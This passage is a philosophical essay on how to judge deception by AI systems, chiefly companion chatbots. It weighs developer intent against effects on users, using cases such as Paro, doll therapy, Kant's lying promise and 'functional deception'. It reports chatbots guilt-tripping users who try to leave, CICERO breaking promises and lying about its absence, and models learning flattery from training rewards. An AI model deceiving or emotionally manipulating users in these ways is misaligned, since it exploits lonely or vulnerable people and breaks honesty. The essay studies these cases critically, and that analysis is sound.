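# Developer intent or user consequences: how to judge deception by AI systems

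## What is deception by an AI system, and whose intention is at issue?

In the broadest sense, an AI system deceives people when its words or behaviour leave them with a false belief. Imitation has been part of the field since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence by whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. A machine that imitates a person can mislead people about what it is, and philosophers, engineers and regulators disagree about how to judge the resulting mistakes. On an intent-based account, the wrongness of a deception depends at least partly on the deceiver's aim, while on an effect-based account it depends on the deception's actual or likely effects on the people deceived.

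The two accounts rarely disagree about an ordinary fraud, since the fraudster means to take the victim's money and takes it. They disagree more often about software, because the company that trained a system, the business that offered it to customers and the person who wrote its instructions may all want different things, and the system may have habits from training that none of them chose.

Companion chatbots, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, are a simple case. Suppose a lonely user opens one after three days away and reads "I missed you." In a typical design, the software computed nothing about her while she was gone. If she believes that it longed for her company, she is almost certainly wrong. The belief may lead her to stay longer than she planned, pay for a subscription, or just feel less alone that evening.

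Real apps produce messages much like this one. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six popular companion apps, say goodbye after a short chat, and collect the reply, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, pleading or a similar tactic to keep the user from leaving. One read, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The sixth app, a wellbeing product called Flourish, produced no such replies. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companion users, includes the words "I've missed you" among accounts of overly emotional language. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers' overreliance on these apps, a user describes a character that responds "as though it is upset" when told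 of an absence. Chatbots don't have to be designed this way. In a conversation from *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbot safety with adolescents, a teenager asks the chatbot to say "I love you", and it declines, explaining that it has no feelings and does not want to mislead.

### Lying, deceiving and being wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that this person believe it to be true. Because the definition depends on what the speaker believes, a true statement can be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking he is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied. Some philosophers drop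 the intention to deceive from the definition, because a guilty witness facing overwhelming evidence can say "I did not do it" without hoping that anyone will believe it, and that still looks like a lie.

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a statement, since a householder can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday. But a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, while deception that fools nobody is only attempted deception. If the lonely user reads "I missed you" and doesn't believe it, nobody has deceived her.

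Researchers who test language models do not always require deception to succeed. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which looks for deception by models on harmless prompts, starts from a definition in psychology that covers any deliberate attempt to deceive, "whether successful or not". A model can therefore have a high rate of deception under that definition even if no one formed a false belief.

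True statements can deceive too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. A companion chatbot could do the same. Asked "do you think about me when I'm gone?", it might answer "I remember everything you've told me", which may be accurate about its stored records and still suggest that it thinks about the user. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) counts strategic omissions and technically true but misleading outputs among the ways an algorithm can deceive.

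Philosophers disagree about whether someone can deceive by honest mistake. Suppose Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. Paul ends up with a false belief, though Steffi has done nothing dishonest. Many philosophers say that she has misled him but not deceived him, because they hold that deceiving is always intentional. Others allow that people can deceive by mistake. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception involving robots can occur whether or not anyone intends it. In this broad sense, deception is causing or sustaining a false belief in someone, intentionally or not. This usage is practical for machines because calling something deception leaves open whether the machine or its maker intended anything.

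Even the broad sense of deception requires a false belief, which some users of companion apps may not hold. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, quotes a user who asks whether others stay strictly inside the "illusion" or regularly acknowledge what is "behind the curtain". Someone who enjoys "I missed you" as a line of fiction is in roughly the position of a novel reader, while someone else may take the same message literally.

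### What the false belief is about

Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* sorts deception by robots into three kinds, according to what the misleading signal is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a diagnostic robot misrepresents a patient's health to tempt the patient into unnecessary treatment. In superficial state deception, the robot signals an ability or inner state that it lacks. The usual worry is a robot that weeps in sympathy but feels nothing. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals an ability that it has. Danaher's example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording.

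"I missed you" is superficial state deception, if it is deception at all. The same app could also commit the other kinds. It might falsely tell the user that a storm is coming and she had better stay in and chat, or it might present itself as a private confidant while recording what she says for advertisers. Danaher thinks that superficial state deception is mostly not deception and that hidden state deception amounts to betrayal. This view matters for deciding when intent should outweigh effects.

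### Whose intention?

Danaher counts a misleading signal as robotic deception only if it serves some ulterior end, which may be the robot's or somebody else's. This raises the puzzle of whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He names it after *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano writes love letters for the handsomer Christian and Roxane falls in love with Christian, believing he wrote them.

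When a system tells a lonely user "I missed you", the intention behind the message could belong to at least four parties. The developer, meaning the people or company that designed and trained the system, may have rewarded messages that bring users back. The deployer, the person or organisation that puts the system to use with others, may be a different firm that licensed the model and instructed it to sound attached. The person who prompts the system may have written the character, and could be a stranger or the lonely user herself, who asked for a devoted partner. The fourth is the system itself, if it can have aims of its own.

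In practice, different parties often hold these roles. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a Meta project for chatbots that send users follow-up messages unprompted. According to training materials from Alignerr, a data company working with Meta, the purpose was to increase user engagement. The characters came from AI Studio, a platform where users design their own. If one of these characters writes "I missed you", Meta decided that it should write first, but a user may have chosen its personality. The FTC (2025), the US consumer-protection agency, evidently had this division in mind when it ordered companion-chatbot companies to explain how they monetise engagement and how they develop and approve characters, "whether company- or user-created".

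A system can also depart from what its developer wanted. Meta meant CICERO, a program that plays the negotiation game *Diplomacy*, to be "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked with. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined its game records and found that it broke promises, and that it proposed alliances while planning an attack. After a ten-minute outage, it told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Any intention behind these messages must therefore come from something other than Meta's stated aim.

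Researchers disagree about whether to look inside the system. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call it "highly controversial" whether even the most advanced models have the kind of beliefs and intentions that traditional definitions of deception require. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds the practical obstacle that what a language model appears to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily play a role when given a description of a situation. A chatbot that says it misses someone may therefore be "in character", which makes it hard to tell what, if anything, it believes about its own feelings.

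Even if researchers got past this and showed that a model favours certain messages because they mislead, they would still need to establish where that aim came from. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compares the model to a person who reads out a misleading script on cue. The listener may well be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. A language model's script may be in the prompt or in patterns learned during training. I think this argument concerns only the origin of the aim and doesn't make the message less harmful, as Shkolnikov also accepts.

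Nobody outside the companies seems to know whose intention, if anyone's, is behind the farewell messages in real companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from optimisation, developers' prompts or side effects of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), and whether the designers know how common the tactics are.

### Intention, motive and foresight

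Suppose the developer's staff did choose the line. Whether they intended the user's false belief still depends on its role in their plan. An agent intends what it aims at, either as an end or as a means to an end. Hardly anyone wants a user to hold a false belief for its own sake, so the question is usually whether the belief is a means. A rough test is whether the plan would still work if the belief failed to form. Say the team wants the user to come back tomorrow. If the message works because she thinks the chatbot missed her, her false belief is the means, and the team intends it even if they never wrote that down. If the message works because most people enjoy it as make-believe, and the team merely expects that some will take it literally, the literal belief is a side effect that the team foresees but does not intend.

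Motive is the reason for having an aim, such as profit or kindness. One team might want subscription income and another might want lonely people to sleep better, and both might set out to create the same false belief. A kind motive therefore does not rule out an intention to deceive.

Two kinds of carelessness rank below intention and foresight. A reckless agent knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Staff would seem reckless if they read many messages from users who plainly think the chatbot loves them, then released the feature anyway with no thought for those users. A negligent agent fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed. Staff would seem negligent if they never thought to test the feature on isolated people, even though isolated people are the market.

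A person can also be reckless about whether a statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael, who has no belief either way about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when in fact it is dangerous. Michael intends Gertrude to believe this but doesn't care whether it is true. Some philosophers think this is deceiving, and they amend the traditional definition so that the deceiver need only lack the belief that the claim is true. A developer who has no view on whether chatbots have feelings, and builds one to claim it has them, is in a position similar to Michael's.

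An effect-based account can judge an AI system by its actual consequences or by those one could have expected. Suppose a team has good evidence that 90% of users will gain one unit of wellbeing from being told "I missed you" and that 10% will lose five units by withdrawing from friends. The expected effect per user is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4. After release, 20% of users withdraw, and the actual effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. The release is therefore justified if judged by its expected consequences, but not if judged by its actual ones. Judging by expected consequences also makes the developer's state of knowledge relevant again, but only what the developer had reason to expect, not what the developer wanted.

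### Three questions about one message

People who ask about the ethics of a deception may be asking whether the act was permissible, who deserves blame for it, or who should pay for the damage or be stopped from doing it again. In *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust*, for example, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2015) ask when a developer may be deceptive in making a computer artefact, then treat the developer's role and responsibility as a further question.

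Whether a team deserves blame and whether users should be compensated can have different answers. A team that tested carefully, expected good results and had bad luck may deserve no blame, but there may still be a good case for making the company compensate the users it hurt. A team that sets out to fool lonely people for money deserves blame even if every user sees through the attempt and there is no damage to repair. Intent seems most relevant to blame, and effects to compensation. The accounts based on intent and on effects conflict most directly over what is permissible.

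A legislature can use both the aim of a practice and the kind of message to decide what to stop. In provisions that concern minors, the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* requires operators of AI companions to take reasonable measures against rewards delivered "with the purpose of" maximising engagement, a test that depends on an aim. The next item on its list covers unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment when a user wants to leave, and depends mainly on the kind of message.

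## Can an AI system deceive people if nobody meant it to?

Oregon's rule on messages that simulate loneliness can apply to a chatbot whether or not its operator wanted anyone to believe it was lonely. Philosophers disagree about whether such a message deceives anyone if nobody meant it to. Much of their debate took place before companion chatbots became popular and was about robots in elderly care, especially a furry robot seal called Paro.

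### The robot seal

Care staff give Paro, a robot seal, to older people, including people with dementia, to stroke and talk to. Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, criticised a set of British principles for robotics, one of which opposes deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users. They took deception to be "the intentional creation of false beliefs", and had in mind the false belief that the robot is a real human or animal. By that standard Paro deceives nobody, since it can comfort a resident without anyone trying to convince her that it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey, who disagree with them, read them as also holding that deception by robots is wrong only when the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for the deceiver's own benefit.

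Sharkey and Sharkey accept that Paro's makers did not intend to deceive anyone. The makers wanted a therapeutic object that would remind people of a pet and relieve some stress. But some residents come to think that Paro is aware of them or has feelings, and Sharkey and Sharkey consider that false belief enough to make it deception. They judge a deception by its likely impact on individuals and society, whatever anyone intended, and they don't conclude that Paro is wrong. They cite evidence that robot pets can improve the wellbeing of vulnerable people, but they worry that relatives will visit less because a resident seems to have company, that residents will confide in a device that passes on what they say, and that people will trust robots with decisions that require understanding robots lack. They admit that some of the evidence of harm is indirect, particularly for young children, because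 leaving babies with robots to study the effects would be unethical.

Part of this dispute is about which false belief the user must hold, rather than about intention. Sorell and Draper ask whether the resident thinks Paro is a seal, while Sharkey and Sharkey ask whether she thinks it cares about her. She could know that it runs on a battery and still believe that it likes being stroked. For companion chatbots, the belief about caring is usually the relevant one, since most people who download such an app know that it is software. So even someone who agrees with Sorell and Draper that deception must be intentional has reason to reject their other condition, that the victim must mistake the machine for a living thing.

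### Dolls, butterflies and honest mistakes

Sharkey and Sharkey use doll therapy to show that deception doesn't need intention. Some care homes give people with dementia ordinary baby dolls, which can bring back memories of parenthood and give them something to talk about. Many come to believe that the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some give up their own bed so it can sleep well. The manufacturer designed the doll as a children's toy and did not intend any of this.

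The example is less clear than it looks because the toymaker isn't the only person involved. A carer who has worked on the ward for a year has presumably seen residents try to feed the dolls, and still hands them out. She may not want anyone to believe that a doll is alive, but she could have expected that some residents would. The example would be clearer if a visiting grandchild left a doll behind and a resident found it and put it to bed, because nobody would have intended or foreseen the false belief. It seems natural to say that the resident is deceived about the doll, but odd to say that the grandchild, or the doll, deceived her. In English, we can say that people are deceived by appearances even when there is no deceiver. Sharkey and Sharkey rely on this when they recommend considering deception from the deceived person's side.

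*Lying*, by the philosopher Sissela Bok, gives some support to the broad sense of deception, in which someone can be deceived without anyone intending it. Bok defines a lie as an intentionally deceptive message that someone states, so a person who passes on false information in good faith, perhaps because she is misinformed, tired or even delusional, has not lied. But Bok thinks that her listener may still have been deceived. The traditional definition of deception and the rough one that Sharkey and Sharkey quote from the philosopher Thomas Carson both require intent, so under either one nobody has deceived the listener. Bok's usage shows that the broad sense is respectable, but leaves open whether it is the better one.

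The remaining examples come from biology. Some edible butterflies have the markings of inedible species, so birds leave them alone. The black form of the peppered moth became dominant in polluted areas because predators had trouble seeing it. Some birds use displays to distract predators from the nest. Biologists call these cases deception without assuming that a moth intends to deceive.

But Bond and Robinson, whose definition Sharkey and Sharkey quote, describe deception in evolution as false communication that "tends to benefit the communicator". That fits the butterfly, whose markings are common because they fool birds, but not the doll. The doll's face has nothing to do with fooling people with dementia, and no doll gains anything when one of them believes it is real. The animal cases are good evidence that deception can exist without intention, but they don't show that causing a false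 belief is always deception.

### Simon's case for dropping intent

Judith Simon (2025), in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, applies the broad definition to current systems. People may take a chatbot for a human being, credit it with understanding or empathy that it lacks, believe fabricated text and images, or assume that it looks up existing text when it generates new text. Someone who fakes a video of a politician usually intends viewers to believe it, but quite possibly nobody intends a student to mistake a chatbot for a search engine.

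Simon gives three reasons for counting misleading AI behavior as deception even when nobody intended it. The harm can occur without intent, though intent matters to how much blame someone deserves. Outsiders often can't tell whether a deception was intended. And dropping the intent requirement makes it easier to hold AI developers responsible for harm.

The first reason is true, but it doesn't settle what to call the harm. Falling down the stairs hurts about as much as being pushed, but we still distinguish between the two. Intent is hard to prove, but courts face that problem in every murder trial and still separate murder from manslaughter by inferring what people meant from what they did. I find the third reason more persuasive, at least in practice. If deception has to be intentional, a company can answer every complaint by saying that it meant no harm, and the complaint may go no further.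 But negligence already covers a company that should have known better, and Simon uses that word when calling for technology companies to answer for harm.

Simon defends the choice by comparing deception with discrimination. In American employment law, an employer who rejects applicants because of their race is guilty of intentional discrimination, called disparate treatment. An employer who gives everyone the same test may still be liable for disparate impact if the test screens out one group much more often than another. Applicants lose the job either way, but the employer's intent is much harder to prove than the test's effect. Simon argues that a standard for deception similar to disparate impact would take more account of the people deception harms.

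Disparate impact requires a comparison, and it isn't obvious what the comparison for deception would be. With a hiring test, one can compare the pass rates of two groups, such as 60% and 30%. But people form some false beliefs about almost every product, so it can't be enough to show that some users are wrong about a chatbot. One could compare two versions of the same product. Suppose 40% of users believe the chatbot misses them when it says so, and 10% believe this after the company removes the line. The line then accounts for a gap of 30 percentage points, which can be measured without knowing what the developer intended.

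The law also gives the employer a defence, since a test with a disparate impact can be lawful if the job requires it. A similar rule for AI would let a care home argue that Paro's benefits justify the confusion it causes, which is close to what Sharkey and Sharkey want. Showing that a system unintentionally deceived people would then not be enough to decide a case against its developer.

The analogy to discrimination law doesn't support dropping the distinction between intended and unintended deception, because the law treats intentional discrimination and disparate impact differently. Under the federal employment statutes, for example, punitive damages are available for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact. Simon says that intent is relevant to blame, then asks whether developers can be *blamed* for harm they did not intend. Disparate impact is a better model for making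 a company change its product or pay for the harm than for deciding how much blame it deserves.

### Deceived or just mistaken?

The main objection to dropping intent is that it leaves no difference between being deceived and making a mistake. People can form false beliefs when a straight stick looks bent in water or when they misread a timetable in a hurry, but calling either case deception would make the word nearly useless. Simon acknowledges that the broad definition blurs this distinction, but accepts that drawback for ethical reasons.

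*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, a 2025 study of ChatGPT users by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who said they had received deceptive responses. The kind they reported most often was oversimplification (53.6%), followed by outdated information (47.3%) and factual inaccuracies (39.5%). Only 16.4% reported fabricated stories. The researchers had chosen these categories in advance, and everyone in the sample had already reported deception, so the figures can't show how common it is among users generally. More importantly, it is hard to see why an outdated answer is deceptive. It would be strange to say that an old atlas deceives readers because it shows countries that no longer exist, even if they come away mistaken about the map of Europe.

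Marchegiani, a philosopher who works on chatbots and autonomy, avoids the problem by focusing on "anthropomorphic false beliefs", meaning mistaken beliefs that a chatbot has human characteristics, instead of deception. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*. If deception requires an intention to mislead, it isn't clear that a humanlike chatbot always deceives. But users' false beliefs can still damage their autonomy, and Marchegiani thinks that damage is what matters.

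On this view, false beliefs damage autonomy because they break the connection between what people intend and what they do. Suppose someone wants to confide in a person who will keep a secret out of loyalty, and types the secret into a chatbot that she believes is human. She has not done what she meant to do, even if the company never wanted to fool her. The intention that matters here is the user's. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, draw on Marchegiani's work to add that the problem can persist when users know they are talking to a chatbot. They may still apply the wrong social rules to it, such as feeling that they owe it a reply, and a label reading "I am an AI" would not necessarily prevent this.

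This is a good way to describe a large class of harms without first agreeing on a definition of deception. But it covers only beliefs about humanlike qualities, so it leaves out a chatbot that invents a storm to keep someone indoors, or one that conceals a recording. It also uses the same name for the belief of a person who spontaneously decides that her toaster is moody and the belief of a person whose app told her every evening that it was lonely. The app did much more to cause the belief than the toaster did, and most people would want a separate word for cases like the app's.

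### Functional deception

The butterfly example suggests a better definition. Functional deception is behaviour that regularly produces false beliefs because doing so has been rewarded or selected for, whether or not anyone intends it. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023) also doesn't require intention, and says that humanlike AI systems need only be capable of "systematically inducing false beliefs in users" to be deceptive. But the old atlas also induces false beliefs systematically, since it misleads every reader who doesn't check the date in the same way. It isn't functionally deceptive, because those false beliefs didn't help to keep the outdated maps in print.

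Software can easily end up using a message because it misleads people, without anyone planning it. Suppose a companion app automatically tests three farewell messages and keeps whichever one gets the most people to stay in the chat. "Goodbye" gets 5% of them to stay, "See you tomorrow" 8%, and "I'll be so lonely without you" 20%. The app makes the third message standard, and nobody at the company ever reads it. No one intended any user to believe that the app gets lonely. But if people stayed because they believed the message, their false belief explains why the app keeps using it.

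The company could test this by showing some users the same message along with a clear statement that the character is fictional and feels nothing. If the share who stay falls from 20% to about 8%, literal belief was probably the main reason people stayed. If it stays near 20%, people may be staying for the drama or out of a habit of politeness. The test isn't perfect, because the statement might also spoil the fun for people who were never fooled. Still, a company can investigate how users behave, whereas an investigation of intent might show only that nobody was thinking about the message at all.

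The three definitions give different answers on the cases so far.

| Case | Did anyone intend the false belief? | Does anyone end up with one? | Is the feature there because it misleads? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edible butterfly with an inedible species' markings | No | Yes, in whatever sense birds have beliefs | Yes |
| Child's doll in a dementia ward | Not the toymaker | Yes | No |
| Outdated chatbot answer | No | Often | No |
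| Farewell message chosen by an automatic test | No | Some users | Yes, if literal belief is what keeps people in the chat |
| Paro | Apparently not | Some residents | Depends on how it comforts them |

Paro's entry may be the most useful, because it turns a dispute about a word into an answerable question. If Paro calms people because it is soft and warm and brings back memories of a pet, then Sorell and Draper are right that its benefits don't rely on a false belief. If it works mainly on residents who think it loves them, and its makers kept refining whatever worked best, then it is functionally deceptive despite their good intentions.

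Robots can also acquire misleading signals through a process much closer to the butterfly's. Sharkey and Sharkey mention a 2007 experiment by Floreano and colleagues in which robots evolved the ability to send deceptive signals to other robots. Nobody programmed the deceptive behaviour, although people designed the conditions in which it evolved. Large language models pick up some of their habits, plausibly including flattery, in a comparable way, through rewards in training. If human raters prefer answers that agree with them, a model may learn to agree, and the flattery pleases them only while they believe it is an honest opinion.

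Functional deception is hard to apply to a misleading statement that a model makes only once, because a single statement has no record of success. It also leaves out false beliefs that are mere by-products, however harmful they are. If a chatbot's cheerful tone leads a few isolated users to think it is in love with them, but the tone is popular for other reasons, the result is not functional deception. Someone who cares mainly about effects will see this as a serious omission. The philosopher Christian Tarsney's standard, which is whether a system leads people away from beliefs they would otherwise endorse, would catch some of these cases. I think functional deception is the best way to separate deception from error when nobody intended to deceive, but developers should have to worry about more than that.

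### When users take part in the illusion

Many users of companion apps know that they are pretending, and some work hard to keep up the pretence, whereas all the definitions so far treat the false belief as something that happens to people. In 1993 Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who had worked at Apple, compared designing computer interfaces with stage magic. When a magician palms a coin, for example, the audience sees it vanish. Tognazzini thought that this was honest as long as the magician didn't claim supernatural powers outside the theatre. He thought a designer could likewise give a computer a warm personality, provided that people could discover it was "nothing but a very fast idiot".

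Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, thinks this makes the audience too passive. A person who treats a robot as a friend is helping to perform the friendship, and shares some responsibility for it with the designer. Coeckelbergh would therefore ask what sort of performance the friendship is and how it affects the people in it, rather than whether it is real. He would mostly replace the word "deception" with "performance". This approach can cover illusions that nobody planned, such as people's attachment to their robot vacuum cleaners. He wants designers to anticipate such illusions by thinking through worst cases.

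The comparison works well for an adult who enjoys a romance with a character she knows to be fictional. It works less well for a person with dementia, who never chose to take part in a performance and may not know that it is one. Sharkey and Sharkey make roughly this distinction when they contrast audiences who know something about robotics with young children and older people with cognitive limitations. Coeckelbergh also relies partly on the contrast between appearance and reality, because his test requires someone to know whether the machine has emotions. He says that a performance of emotion needn't be a problem if everyone knows that it was a show, but is a problem if the claim was that the machine has emotions.

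It is hard to say how many users are pretending. The Uehiro Oxford Institute cites a study in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of phenomenal consciousness to ChatGPT, meaning they thought there is "something it is like" to be ChatGPT. "Some degree" is a low bar, and people may think differently when answering a survey than when chatting. But the figure makes it hard to assume that all users are pretending.

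The media scholar Simone Natale describes a more ordinary kind of participation, which he calls banal deception. The technology misleads users as part of its normal operation, and they "actively exploit their own capacity to fall into deception" because it makes the technology easier or more pleasant to use. For example, people talk to a voice assistant as if it were listening to them because that is simpler than thinking about speech recognition. Zhan and colleagues take from Natale the idea that the machine needs no motive and no understanding of its user. They also say that designers can arrange the context to play on people's biases, so banal deception may be carefully planned by people who know exactly how users will react.

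Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, apply the concept to chatbots, whose friendliness makes them easy to use but also misleads users. They suggest that if users help to produce the deception, they may be able to stop doing so, through greater awareness or tools that interrupt the conversation. They concede that it may seem harsh to imply that users are complicit, and one of their own examples shows how harsh it can be. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide contend that ChatGPT gradually became his main source of companionship and reinforced his emotional dependence on it. Narwane and colleagues ask whether users in such cases become active participants in their own deception, while noting that children are less able to resist.

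Participation in this sense differs from consent. Every fraud victim contributes to the fraud, if only by trusting the fraudster, but that doesn't make it a joint project. A user's tendency to see a mind in a chatbot likewise contributes to her false belief. She agrees to the illusion only if she knows it is one, as a theatre audience does. The people in Zhan and colleagues' survey seem to have had a similar view. When asked who was responsible for ChatGPT's misleading answers, 50.5% named its designers, 21.4% ChatGPT itself and 10% users.

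Some philosophers compare chatbots with fiction. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) treats talking to a chatbot as engaging with a fictional character, but still holds AI companies morally responsible when this leads to harm. Unlike a novelist, a company can monitor how people use its chatbot and keeps some control over it after release. In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, Friend and Goffin (2025) also find the comparison with interactive fiction illuminating but don't think it resolves the ethical concerns.

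Babel and colleagues sort systems by what they claim about themselves, setting aside what users attribute to them. At level 0, a system claims nothing human, like an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner, even if its owner gives it a name. At level 1, it has humanlike features but reminds people that it is a machine. At level 2, it talks like an agent with goals of its own ("I believe in you! Keep going!") and doesn't correct anyone who takes this at face value. At level 3, it claims feelings or a lasting self. A vacuum cleaner that announced "I love to vacuum!" would be at level 3, but would drop to level 1 if it added that it was only joking and couldn't love anything. The companion app Replika, which tells users that it loves and misses them, is at level 3. Babel and colleagues would permit level 3 claims only in rare cases, such as keeping a suicidal person talking until human help arrives.

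Anyone can apply these levels by reading a system's claims on the screen, without knowing what the developer or the user was thinking. But a claim may not produce a false belief. The vacuum cleaner's declaration of love probably fools nobody, while a level 2 fitness coach might fool many people. The paper is also inconsistent about intention, since it says that anthropomorphic deception can be "intentional or unintentional" and then defines deception as a deliberate act. The levels seem more useful as a record of what a product invites people to believe, and someone would still have to check whether people believe it.

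### What depends on the definition

The definition of deception determines what evidence a person needs before accusing a company of it. Under Sorell and Draper's definition, the accuser needs evidence of what people at the company were trying to do. Under Sharkey and Sharkey's, a survey of users might be enough. To show functional deception, the accuser would need something like the results of the farewell experiment, or records of what the system was rewarded for. Companies hold most of that data, which is an argument for making them disclose it.

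Sorell and Draper use intention to decide both what counts as deception and whether it is wrong, but the two questions can be answered separately. Someone could agree with Sharkey and Sharkey that causing a false belief unintentionally is deception, and still think that only deliberate deception is seriously wrong. Someone else could reserve the word for intentional cases, and still think that carelessly misleading a lonely person is just as bad as deceiving her.

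Paro's makers could therefore concede that the seal deceives some residents and keep selling it because it does those residents more good than harm. Even if the makers insist that they have never deceived anyone, they could still owe the residents' families a warning not to visit less because of the robot.

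## How do ethical theories that weigh intention judge a deceptive design?

Paro's makers apparently meant well, so we can't learn from their case how much a bad intention would matter. To examine that, suppose two companies release identical companion chatbots, with the same code, messages and advertising, and both chatbots greet returning users with "I missed you." Each company has 10,000 users, of whom 2,000 believe the message and therefore pay for longer subscriptions. Of those 2,000, 300 gradually stop seeing their friends.

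Staff at the exploitative company worked out that lonely people would pay more for a program they thought was fond of them, so they wrote the line to create that false belief. At the careless company, a writer felt that the line suited the character, colleagues liked it, and nobody considered that a user might believe it.

These two products are identical, so any difference in the verdict has to come from what was in the makers' minds. In practice, though, a company that wants to exploit loneliness will probably build a different product from one that doesn't.

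### Kant on false promises and kind lies

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known arguments that deceiving people is wrong whatever the consequences. His *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contrasts two ways of telling someone not to make a lying promise. One is advice, such as "Don't do it, because you will lose your credit if people find out", which someone sure of never being caught can ignore. The other is a moral command, which forbids the lying promise in itself, whatever the person wants.

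Kant's test is whether the person could want everyone to act on the same principle. His example is a man who needs money and promises to repay a loan, knowing that he won't. The man's plan works only because other people are more honest. If everyone in distress made false promises, Kant argues, nobody would believe such promises, and people "would laugh about every such utterance as vain pretense".

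The exploitative company is in much the same position. If every business that wanted money had its software profess affection, users would presumably stop believing it. But this is a prediction about psychology, and it could be wrong. People respond to flattery and advertising even when they know they are insincere, so the practice might still work if every company adopted it.

Kant also argues that the false promise uses the lender merely as a means, and this argument doesn't depend on that prediction. A passenger can use a bus driver as a means of getting to work without wronging him, because the driver knows what the passenger is doing and agrees to it. The lender can't agree to the borrower's plan, because it works only while he doesn't know about it. If he knew, he might still hand over the money as a gift, but then the borrower would not have deceived him. Similarly, a user who knew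 what the exploitative company was doing might still pay for the chatbot as entertainment, but she could not agree to pay on the basis of a false belief that it missed her.

The careless company would lose some subscribers if it announced that the character feels nothing, but it has no plan that depends on keeping users ignorant. Its users haven't agreed to be misled either, but nobody deliberately made it impossible for them to agree.

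In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), Kant replied to the French writer Benjamin Constant, who had objected that a duty to tell the truth without exceptions would oblige a householder to tell a murderer where his friend is hiding. Constant proposed that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant rejected this exception. He defined a lie as an intentionally false declaration to another person, and refused to add, as the jurists of his time did, that it must injure somebody. He thought a lie always injures "mankind generally", because it weakens the trust in declarations on which contracts and other rights depend. He also distinguished harming someone from wronging them. The householder's true answer may harm his friend, but only by accident, whereas a lie is wrong even if everyone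 is better off for it.

Timmermann (2025) reports in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* that interpreters have called the essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse". But someone can disagree with Kant about the murderer and still use his argument against the exploitative company. Kant was discussing a person who has to answer yes or no, whereas no one is forcing a company to have its chatbot talk about its feelings. Constant's exception wouldn't help the company either, since the truth about a chatbot's feelings doesn't put anyone else in danger.

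Suppose the exploitative company had instead wanted only to help lonely people sleep. Kant would still call the message a lie. His reason seems stronger here than in the case of the householder, who lies once, to a murderer, because a company that permits kind lies makes the same exception for all its users. If a user asks "are you only saying that to make me feel better?", she can learn nothing from the answer. Kant similarly says that a man who is asked whether he intends to speak the truth, and who first wants to consider possible exceptions, is already potentially a liar ("in potentia").

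In the 1797 essay, Kant holds liars responsible even for effects they could not have foreseen. Suppose the householder tells the murderer that his friend is out, not knowing that the friend has slipped away. The murderer then meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant says the householder must answer for the death, but would be answerable for nothing if he had told the truth. On this reasoning, the exploitative company must answer for a user who stays in to be with the chatbot and is hurt in a fire. Many people would find that too harsh, since it makes responsibility depend on chance (the problem of moral luck). How Kant would judge the careless company is less clear. It told no lie, because nobody there was trying to declare anything, but it put a false sentence in front of 10,000 people, so it can't claim the protection that he gives to the truthful.

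### A means or a side effect

The doctrine of double effect comes from Catholic moral theology and is mostly about killing. Thomas Aquinas argued that a person may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version by Joseph Mangan from 1949. Someone may do an act that will have both a good and a bad effect, provided that:

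1. the act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
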